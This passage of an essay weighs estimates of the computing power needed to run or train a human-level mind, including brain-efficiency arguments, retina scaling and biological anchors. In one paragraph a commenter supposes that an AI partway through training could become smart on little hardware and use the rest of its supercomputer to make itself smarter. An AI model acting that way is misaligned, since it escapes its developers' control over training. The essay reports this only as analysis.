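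Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes the case for culture more fully. Vinding argues that the large gain in human ability came gradually, long after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, and has sped up in recent centuries. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science and mathematics as people have now, but nobody around them could teach these subjects. Yudkowsky also saw the problem, warning that nuclear weapons are not evidence of better brain algorithms to the extent that people have them because they have writing.

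If Hanson and Vinding are right, the gap between what chimpanzees and humans have achieved, such as the moon landing, overstates what a better brain algorithm can do. The rest of the gap need not come from better hardware, since the brains that once made stone axes were about the same size as the brains that later did physics. What a mind has learned can therefore matter enormously while its hardware stays the same. But learned knowledge has to be stored. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that most tools depend on "thousands of small insights" from a large community rather than on a few key ones. If human ability also depends on many small insights, an old computer's small memory would be a serious problem even with an excellent algorithm.

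### How engineers compare with evolution

If evolution is a poor designer, engineers should be able to beat it at other tasks. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution will arrive. To make that estimate, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had to decide whether a human-level program would need more or less compute than the brain. Cotra drew on Paul Christiano's comparisons between evolved and engineered designs, which are included in Scott Alexander's review of the report, *Biological Anchors* (2022). The table shows Christiano's estimates, each rounded to a power of ten.

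| Engineered device | What he compared | Result against the evolved version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | time to repay the energy cost of making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | time to repay the energy cost of making it | 100 times worse |
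| Light detector | overall performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move | energy used | 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | operations per second per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | energy cost of making it | 10,000 times worse |

Many of these figures are guesses. For example, Christiano estimated from the kidney's share of the body's weight that it uses half a watt. He compared this with a dialysis machine, which draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or 170 watts on average. The sample also leaves out some of the engineers' worst failures because, as Christiano noted, an artificial version of many organs would be useless if it were a hundred times less efficient, so few people try to build one.

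In energy and materials, evolved systems usually outperform engineered ones by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, even though evolution works in small steps. This weakens the argument that the brain is wasteful because of the way evolution works. Cotra assumed that AI would do ten times worse than nature. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a human-level program would then need 10^16, which is 25 million times what a 1996 desktop could do.

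The comparisons are much weaker evidence about thinking. A kidney and a dialysis machine both clean blood, so anyone can measure how much energy each uses to clean the same amount. For the brain and the graphics chip, Christiano had to compare operations per watt, using an assumed number of operations for the brain. The claim about old computers depends on how much thinking each could get out of an operation, which this comparison of hardware doesn't measure.

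Cotra also compared how impressive AI systems and animals with similar computing power seemed, and judged that a program that plays the computer game StarCraft was roughly on a par with a honeybee. Alexander responded, "I have no idea what this means. Impressive at what?" He also pointed out that, before looking at any examples, one could guess that either humans or evolution would be the better designer, because human designers ought to do better than blind chance but many biological processes are still far beyond human technology.

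Evolution and human engineers also work under very different constraints. In a 2020 comment on *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, Gavin Taylor noted that organisms have to assemble and reproduce themselves from organic materials at ordinary temperatures, using only the energy they can collect. Evolution also selects for survival rather than for any one measure of performance, so few of its solutions will be optimal unless the pressure for them was strong. In Taylor's experience, biology is a good place to look for high-efficiency solutions. Energy was scarce for most animals, so we should expect evolution to have done well at saving it. It is less certain that evolution also found an algorithm with few operations. Such an algorithm would save energy, but evolution could reach it only through a sequence of small, useful changes.

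AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposed a more systematic study, which would collect data on more than thirty problems, from flying to pumping blood, to find out how efficient engineers' designs were when they first matched evolution's. The page reports no results. Such data would be useful because the first design to match nature often does so by brute force. But it would tell us more about the first human-level AI than about the best possible one, which is what people have in mind when they say that a 1996 desktop would be enough.

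### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell compared the brain with the best practical computer that could run on ten watts, starting with energy. A computer must give off a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, for each bit of information it erases. Reliable parts need more energy than this minimum, and he argued that the wires that carry signals between them do too. He estimated that the brain's signaling needs about one watt. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, would need another tenth of a watt to one watt if each one does something like a multiplication at moderate precision. By his count the brain uses about ten watts, so he concluded that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

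Cannell then defended the slowness of neurons, arguing that a brain running at the speed of a modern chip, about a million times faster, would need ten megawatts. On only ten watts, a machine can run fast over a small memory or slowly over a very large one, and he thought the large memory was much more useful for something that has to learn from a lifetime of experience. He wrote that a single graphics chip from 2021 could match the brain in operations per second but had less than a thousandth of its memory. The old desktops fell far short of the brain in both speed and memory.

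His main evidence about circuits came from vision. People can recognize a complicated scene in 0.1 to 1 second. Each stage of processing takes about ten milliseconds, so recognition takes a dozen to a hundred steps, which he considered close to the minimum. The first layers of artificial networks trained on natural images also tend to resemble the first visual area of the cortex. He took this as a sign that evolution and engineers had found the same good solution.

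Finally, he argued that the brain learns well from limited data. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero reached champion level at Go after about 40,000 games, about as many as he thought a human professional plays in ten years. But AlphaZero examines many more imagined positions for each move, so the human seems to learn more from each position. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 billion words, while an older person has encountered perhaps 10 billion.

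Cannell used this against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) had described intelligence as a complex system of specialized, interdependent parts. Cannell thought that the brain mostly runs one general learning method, that evolution had found this method several times, and that the intelligence it produces is proportional to the compute used in training. On this view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Its larger size gives people about three times as much training compute, and their longer childhoods give them another factor of three. This was enough for language, and culture then produced much of the remaining difference from other primates.

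If this is right, two premises of the argument from evolution are wrong. General reasoning is not really new, because it runs on learning machinery far older than our species. People differ from chimpanzees largely because they have more hardware and more time to learn, rather than a better algorithm. Cannell expected software to improve on the brain's algorithms, but not by much.

### The replies to Cannell

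The objections to Cannell's physics were strong. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a writer using the name DaemonicSigil argued that Cannell had confused what physics forbids with what engineers find difficult. Erasing a bit reliably need not use more energy than the Landauer limit, because a machine can in principle recover most of the energy used to store it, and moving a bit need not use any. DaemonicSigil calculated that a digital multiplication of the precision Cannell had in mind needs at least about 0.3 electronvolts of energy, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000 for the brain's method.

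Cannell replied that he had meant the kind of computers people know how to build, which do not recover this energy, and that nobody knows whether computers that do recover it will ever be practical. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Open Philanthropy had consulted experts a few years earlier, and they also differed. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), David Wolpert thought the brain's huge energy use was a reason to presume that evolution had heavily optimized its energy efficiency. Both can be right, since the brain may be the best that evolution could do with cells and still be far from what physics permits.

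Even the narrower claim about conventional machines was disputed. A forum member who admired Cannell's analysis but couldn't assess it offered a prize for checking it, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the outcome. One winning entry calculated that a hundred meters of ordinary coaxial cable would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, while Cannell had given about 10 as the theoretical minimum. This shows that his minimum is not a law of physics, although a thick cable can't replace the tiny wires in a chip or a brain. Steven Byrnes, another winner, rejected Cannell's picture of a wire as a row of tiny tiles that each copy the bit to the next, because the voltage in a short wire rises almost everywhere at once. The organizer, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, ended up "much more skeptical".

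Other critics thought that energy was the wrong thing to measure. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* said that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another recalled a comparison from an earlier discussion, that birds may use less energy per mile than jets, but jets are faster and carry passengers. Anyone building an AI cares about what it can do for the money. If it used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, which is less than most people earn. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculated that all the world's power would run only 250 million such machines, but he agreed that the supply of chips was a far tighter limit than energy.

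These replies seriously weaken the idea that efficient brains rule out superhuman AI, but they don't support the idea that an old computer would be enough. A brain the size of a factory can make up for inefficiency with more hardware, but someone with a 1996 desktop has no more to add. That person needs high ability per unit of compute and per byte of memory, and neither depends much on thermodynamics or the price of electricity.

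One commenter in the thermodynamics thread argued that Cannell's real target was the idea that an AI partway through training might find a way to be just as smart on the equivalent of "a 1998 PC's hardware", and then use the rest of its supercomputer to become smarter. The commenter concluded that the laws of physics alone could not rule this out. Cannell also had to show that nothing that needed much less computation than neural networks and their enormous training would work. Cannell called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware, and said his record of predictions supported it.

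Another critic in the thread went further and said that the software argument included no complete case about general reasoning, only the evidence on vision and some remarks about deep learning. This seems right. Recognizing a scene in a hundred steps shows that the brain uses few steps, but billions of neurons may be active in each step, and the step count doesn't show how many of them the task requires. The resemblance between brains and artificial networks doesn't show that either is efficient. Evolution and training both work by gradual improvement, so they may have arrived at the same method because it is the easiest one to reach that way, and a method that needs much less computation might be out of reach for both.

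Cannell's failure to rule out such a method is not evidence that one exists. The argument from evolution gives good reason to expect large reductions in computation on tasks like arithmetic, and some reason to expect reductions on other kinds of deliberate reasoning. It gives very little reason to expect them on perception and the other things the brain has done for hundreds of millions of years. A mind on a 1996 desktop would have to do all of these together with about 1/250,000 of the brain's computation. If even a thousandth of the brain's work is already as efficient as it can be, that part alone would require 10^11 operations per second, or 250 times what the desktop could deliver.

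## The opposing view that computers must first match the brain

Moravec came to think that computers were far too slow for AI while he was a student in McCarthy's own laboratory at Stanford. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using pictures from a television camera, and the computer took several minutes to process each picture. He often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change to the program had helped, so a single test could take hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, so he couldn't try them.

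Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that the PDP-10s AI researchers used were between 100,000 and a million times too slow to match natural human abilities such as seeing and hearing. He thought that the human visual system handles ten pictures a second and applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of a million points, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a computer could skip the parts of a picture that didn't matter. He also compared how fast brains and computers could change state. Forty billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second could produce 4 × 10^13 bits of change per second, while a PDP-10 produced fewer than 10^7.

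A million PDP-10s, at half a million instructions per second each, would perform only 5 × 10^11 operations per second. An ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could do a fifth of that, so on these figures Yudkowsky's guess about 2008 would have been nearly right. Moravec expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power within about ten years. His later estimates were much higher.

Moravec also had an answer for people who hoped that a cleverer program could substitute for faster hardware. He wrote that researchers already knew brute-force ways to solve most of their problems but lacked the computing power to run them. They therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He compared this to designing the perfect airplane from first principles. With a powerful enough engine almost anything will fly, and people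 can learn from a bad airplane how to build a better one. This overstated what brute force could do, since nobody knew any method for common sense. But it gives a reason to want fast computers even if the final program doesn't need them.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In the late 1980s Moravec based a new estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because researchers understood its circuits unusually well and had written vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book, went through the calculation. The retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, but only a million nerve fibers carry its results to the brain. Each fiber reports on one small patch of the image, for example on whether it contains an edge or something moving, and does so about ten times a second. Vision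 programs needed at least 100 instructions to work out each result. The total is therefore:

1,000,000 fibers × 10 results per second × 100 instructions per result = 10^9 instructions per second

This was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the retina's by a scaling factor. He estimated that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. In 1988 he compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gave 10^13 operations per second. He used the same factor in the 1990s, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. In his 1998 paper he scaled by volume alone, which raised the estimate to 10^14. His figure for the retina was still 10^9, so the whole increase came from the choice of scaling factor.

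The journal published comments on the paper. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, mostly questioned Moravec's account of the history of AI, while Sandberg questioned the scaling from retina to brain. Sandberg thought it wrong to compare the tissues by volume, because the retina has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing. He preferred to count neurons, of which the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's answer might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this must be a slip, because counting neurons gives 10^12 to 10^13, which is less than Moravec's 10^14.

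Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same energy and materials. He therefore expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He admitted that the retina is atypical and that he couldn't tell which way this biased the result. Evolution may have packed its circuits unusually tightly because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. Alternatively, the need to be transparent may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

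Scaling by volume is reasonable, but the figure of 100,000 is doubtful. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) describes the retina's circuitry as a tenth of a millimeter thick and two centimeters across, which would make the brain about 50,000 times as large. By the usual anatomical measurements, the human retina covers about 11 square centimeters and is about a quarter of a millimeter thick. That makes the brain only about 5,500 times as large and lowers the estimate to roughly 5 × 10^12. The retina calculation can therefore give anything from 10^12 to 10^14. The best desktops of 2008 could reach the lowest of these figures, but a 1996 desktop fell far short of it.

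Moravec used chess to check his estimate that the brain is equivalent to a computer running 10^14 instructions per second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for the estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-thousandth would also have seemed plausible if Deep Blue had won with a hundredth of the speed.

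Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, thought the claim that existing computers suffice could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second. The retina calculation supports this even without scaling up to the whole brain. At 10^9 instructions for each second of sight, a PDP-10 would need 33 minutes, and a 1996 desktop 2.5 seconds, to do one second of the retina's work alone.

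This is a good objection to the idea that an old computer could do everything a person does. It has less force against a mind that communicates only in text, which doesn't need a retina. People who have been blind from birth are no less intelligent than anyone else. But they may still be using the brain's visual hardware. Bostrom cites an experiment in which people blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille.

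### Abilities that arrived with faster computers

Moravec's other main argument came from the history of AI. In the 1998 paper, he wrote that general computer power had grown a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS. The early laboratories had some of the largest computers of the day. They used aging PDP-10s during the 1970s and bought Vaxes for $100,000 each in the early 1980s, and by the mid-1980s researchers had their own workstations for about $10,000. The machines became cheaper and more numerous but hardly faster. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to do things that had long seemed out of reach.

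Moravec matched these abilities to computer speeds. At 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could track a complicated gray patch, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He estimated that finding an object in a cluttered scene would take 10,000 MIPS, because existing programs needed about an hour to do it at 10 MIPS. Programs that read printed text had improved in a similar way. At 10 MIPS they recognized letters with hand-designed detectors, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

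In *Robots, After All*, Moravec explained why so many AI researchers had thought 1 MIPS would be enough for any human skill. The first computers did the work of thousands of clerks, so they seemed far more powerful than a person. But arithmetic is unnatural for the brain, which uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If someone could rewire a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be a million times faster than a 1 MIPS computer. Moravec thought the early researchers had compared computers with people at the task that made people look weakest. This comparison may partly explain McCarthy's remark that programs had plenty of speed and memory.

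According to Moravec, this opinion also affected what the laboratories bought. When Hanson asked why AI researchers hadn't used supercomputers, Moravec said the main reason was lack of money. But he added that McCarthy and others had not believed more computing power was necessary and passed this attitude on to generations of students.

Hanson's strongest point was that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting, where progress had followed the speed of computers, precisely because they thought computing power limited those fields. They had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason for progress on those to follow hardware. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He said most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions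 of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. That did not fully answer Hanson, since a faster computer doesn't come with that knowledge, and someone or something would still have to acquire it.

Pressed further, Moravec conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, other bottlenecks would appear. In his simple model, a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, and the price of computing halves every year. On the same budget, they will all have computers as powerful as a brain in year 20. If the funders fire all but ten and spend the savings on hardware, those ten will have such computers in year 14. Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then, however good their machines were, so even in his view matching the brain's power was necessary but not sufficient.

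The history counts against McCarthy's view, because thirty years of work on 1 MIPS computers produced so little of what he thought they could do. But it does not show whether a new ability needs a fast computer to run, or whether researchers may need one only to find the program, which might then run on a much slower computer. The programs that took an hour to find an object at 10 MIPS needed more speed to be useful in a robot, but a better program might not have. Moravec's matching of abilities to speeds cannot separate these possibilities, because it compares each period's programs only with that period's computers.

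Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In *After Life*, he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty, or about 2028. By 1998 he had raised the requirement to 10^14, but he still expected home computers to meet it before 2030. According to Bostrom, the supercomputer Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 by 2005, and a graphics card that sold for $1,600 in 2022 comes close to it. In Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on forecasts based on biology, an imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for around 2010. This is unfair to the real Moravec, who expected the most expensive machines to be powerful enough by about then but thought their owners would have better uses for them than imitating one human being.

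### Estimates of function and estimates of simulation

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to produce the same results as a piece of brain, using an efficient program of any kind. At 10^14 operations per second, there are only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that do the work of a group of about a thousand neurons without representing them separately. A simulation also copies the brain's parts, and the computing power it needs depends on how much detail it includes.

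The lower end of Bostrom's range, 10^14, is Moravec's estimate of what it would take to reproduce the brain's function. The upper end, 10^17, is for a fairly simple simulation of the brain. Bostrom calculated it by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. Replacing each group of a thousand neurons with a more efficient program could lower the requirement to Moravec's figure. But if researchers had to build a working brain before they could understand such groups, they would reach human-level AI before they could make this reduction.

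In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil separately estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's function and to simulate the brain. One of his estimates for function came from a model of how people locate sounds, which needed about 10^11 calculations per second. The brain regions that do this contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. His other estimates for function went up to 10^15, and he adopted 10^16 to be cautious. He estimated that a simulation including the detailed behavior of every neuron would need 10^19.

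Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is about simulating a particular person's brain in enough detail that the simulation would think and act as that person would. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how much detail this would take, so they estimated the computing power needed for each level, from groups of neurons down to single molecules. Most participants at the workshop behind the report expected emulation to succeed at a level between modeling each neuron's signals and modeling the chemistry inside it, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second.

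In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler estimated the brain's computing capacity by comparing machines with the parts of the brain that do the same tasks. A speech recognition system that approached human accuracy needed about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler supposed that this task occupies about a thousandth of the brain, which implies 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole. For translation at one sentence per second, he put the machine's needs at 10^11 FLOP/s and the brain's share at a hundredth, which implies 10^13 FLOP/s. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would probably exceed the brain's basic capacity. These estimates depend on the fractions, which are guesses. A person who transcribes speech also understands it, connects it with other things and remembers some of it, so it is hard to say how much of the brain's activity is used for transcription.

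Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy and compared several methods of estimating the answer. The one he trusted most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. He estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and assumed each requires 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. The upper figure is based on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that limit, a 20-watt brain at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, and a FLOP normally involves more than one erasure.

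| Source | What the computer reproduces | Kind of estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | speech recognition or translation, scaled up | function | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1988 | the retina's results, scaled up 10,000 times | function | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | the retina's results, scaled up 100,000 times | function | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | the results of each brain region | function | 10^14 to 10^15 (he adopted 10^16) |
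| Carlsmith | the brain's mechanisms, in as much detail as its tasks require | between the two | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | every signal at every synapse | simple simulation | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | the detailed behavior of every neuron | simulation | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | groups of neurons | simulation | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | the signals of each neuron | simulation | 10^18 |
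| Sandberg and Bostrom | the electrical behavior of each part of a neuron | simulation | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | the cell's chemistry as well | simulation | 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | single molecules | simulation | 10^43 |

If simulating a brain's electrical behavior takes 10^22 operations per second and doing its job takes 10^14, the second estimate is 100 million times lower because it leaves out biological detail that doesn't affect the result. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would likewise take vastly more computation than the calculator's sums, but this doesn't show that anyone can do the sums in fewer steps. The gap between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that a better program could cut the computation by another factor of 250,000, which would bring the job within reach of a 1996 desktop. Since the lower estimate already leaves out the biological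 detail, that reduction would have to come from a more efficient way of thinking.

A more basic limitation is that the estimates all concern how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith says that none of his methods gives the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way or that of current AI. Bostrom claimed more than such estimates can support when he wrote that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded" in the 1970s because the hardware was too weak. Even if 10^14 operations per second would be enough, it does not follow that 10^8 would be too few. That conclusion also requires that no program could be much more efficient than the brain, and the evidence for this is good for vision but poor for general reasoning.

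Experts also disagree about how to interpret the evidence about the brain. According to Carlsmith, some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for proof that more detail matters, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that a simpler model would do. Nobody has settled the matter even for *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of its neural connections since 1986, but they have not yet built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Computers fast enough to run a simple model of 302 neurons have been cheap for decades, so in this case researchers mostly lack knowledge rather than computing power.

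### Low estimates from behavior

Another way to estimate what a mind needs is to measure the information a person takes in and gives out, rather than study the brain's parts. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes a study of this kind by Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research.

Landauer reviewed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, short passages of music and nonsense syllables. They took memory tests minutes to days later. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory would help. Often, other people took the same test without seeing or hearing the material, which showed how many answers an intelligent person could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the two groups' scores into bits and divided it by the time spent learning. The result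 was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

Merkle concluded that people might be able to build a machine with human skills and abilities using little more hardware than they had in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". McCarthy and Yudkowsky made similar claims, but Merkle supported his with a measurement.

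Landauer measured memory rather than speed, but old computers were short of both. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes, which is several hundred thousand times Landauer's figure. If Landauer's figure is right, the knowledge a person acquires in a lifetime would fit on the disk of a late-1990s home computer.

There are several reasons to think that a mind needs more memory than Landauer estimated. He did not measure how much people learn from practicing a skill such as riding a bicycle, and he left out working memory. His tests also measured only what people added to knowledge they already had. Remembering that a picture showed a dog in a kitchen takes few bits if one already knows what dogs and kitchens look like, but a computer would have to store that knowledge too. Some of what a person starts with comes from the genes, which by Moravec's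 count hold a few billion bits. That is also a small number, but it is the size of the instructions for growing a brain, not of the resulting brain, and the computer needs room for whatever it is actually using. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in a very large brain simulation. His program instead recomputed them all at every step, which saved memory but required far more computation.

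In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, found a similarly low rate for behavior. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit of information, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar results for video games, memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, so nearly all of that information has no effect on what a person does at the time.

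A computer of 1970 could easily send and receive 10 bits per second, but the size of a question and its answer doesn't limit how much computation it takes to get from one to the other. Choosing among thirty legal chess moves produces about 5 bits, yet by Moravec's count, Deep Blue did the equivalent of almost 6 × 10^14 instructions if it spent three minutes on a move. Moravec also describes a program that proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions over five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, though whether the conjecture was true is only one bit of information.

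A small output doesn't show that producing it takes a lot of work, either, because a machine could in principle look up every reply in a table and calculate almost nothing. But a table covering every possible minute of input at 10 bits per second would need 2^600 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A practical mind has to lie somewhere between such a table and a program that stores very little and works everything out, and we can't determine where from measurements of behavior. Zheng and Meister treated the slow output as a puzzle about what the brain's billions of neurons are doing, not as evidence that the neurons do very little.

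### Yudkowsky's reply to Moravec

Yudkowsky rejected this way of estimating what an AI needs. In a post of 18 November 2008, collected in the debate book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he recalled that he used to talk about when "human-equivalent hardware" would arrive, as Moravec did. He stopped when he realized that the numbers apply only to a program that exactly reproduces the brain's algorithms. A program that people had designed for fast serial processors would "toss the numbers out the window", and the hardware it needed would depend on how smart its designers were. Feeling betrayed, he decided to make only qualitative predictions. He didn't keep to this entirely, since he made his guess about the desktop computer two weeks later.

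Moravec had already granted much of the case that existing computers could suffice. In his reply to Sandberg in the 1998 commentary, he wrote that the brain is limited to shallow masses of very slow components, unlike robots with fast serial processors. In *Ripples and Puddles* he described a trade-off between computing power and the difficulty of finding the program. Imitating the brain neuron by neuron takes a very powerful computer but doesn't require discovering efficient algorithms, while imitating it in larger pieces takes a smaller computer but requires searching through many more possible programs. At the extreme, he allowed that a humanlike program might run on existing computers, and that devising it might take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses". He also allowed that the best program might need many times the power of a personal computer and be too hard for any human to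 devise, and wrote, "We don't know."

Yudkowsky was right that the brain's computing power is not a minimum for AI. But a program that doesn't copy the brain could also need more computing power than the brain, particularly if its designers are not very clever. His objection therefore removes Moravec's reason for thinking a 1996 desktop was too weak, but gives no reason to think it was powerful enough.

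## The view that a mind may be cheap to run but expensive to find

Moravec and Yudkowsky argued mostly about how much computing power a finished mind needs to run. But somebody has to find the program first, and that can take far more work than running it. A computer can check a twelve-character password almost instantly, but someone who doesn't know the password may have to try up to 5 × 10^23 combinations. If human-level programs are like this, a 1996 desktop might be able to run one even though its owner had no way to find it.

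Only a few known processes have produced a capable mind or anything close to one. Evolution produced the human brain, childhood turns a baby's brain into an adult's, and developers train AI systems. In 2020 Cotra used all three to estimate the total computation needed to train AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, whereas Moravec had estimated the speed of a machine that could run a mind. She assumed that developers would use the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and would have two to five years to work out a design. Her figures therefore estimate the computation needed by developers with 2020 knowledge, which may be far more than the minimum possible.

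### The computation in a human lifetime

The simplest estimate treats growing up as a training run. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds). Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity.

Cannell put the total compute for a lifetime between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, assuming a brain that does 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) used the low end of this estimate and noted that training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 was far from a human-level mind, so a lifetime's worth of compute is not enough if the learning method is worse than a child's.

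Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could have done 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, as long as a person takes. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about 21,000 years, a 2008 desktop 320,000 years, and a 1996 desktop 80 million years.

The estimate that seems to rule out developing a mind on an old desktop assumes that the learner computes at the brain's speed, which is the point in dispute. Suppose that a 1996 desktop could run a human-level mind in real time, and that the mind learned as it ran, as people do. Its whole upbringing would take only 4 × 10^17 FLOP. The desktop could do that in 32 years, and a 2008 desktop could do it in about seven weeks if the program divided its work among the processor's cores. Anyone who already believes that the finished mind would fit on such a machine therefore has little reason to think that raising it would take too much computation.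 The harder problem is to find the program that the mind starts with, before it has learned anything.

Cotra did not expect developers to build a system that learns as efficiently as a child. By her count, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. She also thought that training a mind was more like manufacturing an organ than running one. In Christiano's comparisons, human-made products typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as natural ones. She "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, to 10^27.

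Even this seemed too low to Cotra, because it implied a substantial chance that someone could already have trained such a model for less than the roughly one million dollars it cost to train AlphaStar. Companies would surely have done so if they could. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted figures up to 10^27, which moved the median to about 10^28. The fact that companies hadn't trained such a model is good evidence that nobody in 2020 knew how to do it cheaply. It is much weaker evidence against cheap methods that nobody had thought of, because companies can't invest in those.

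### Training a network the size of a brain

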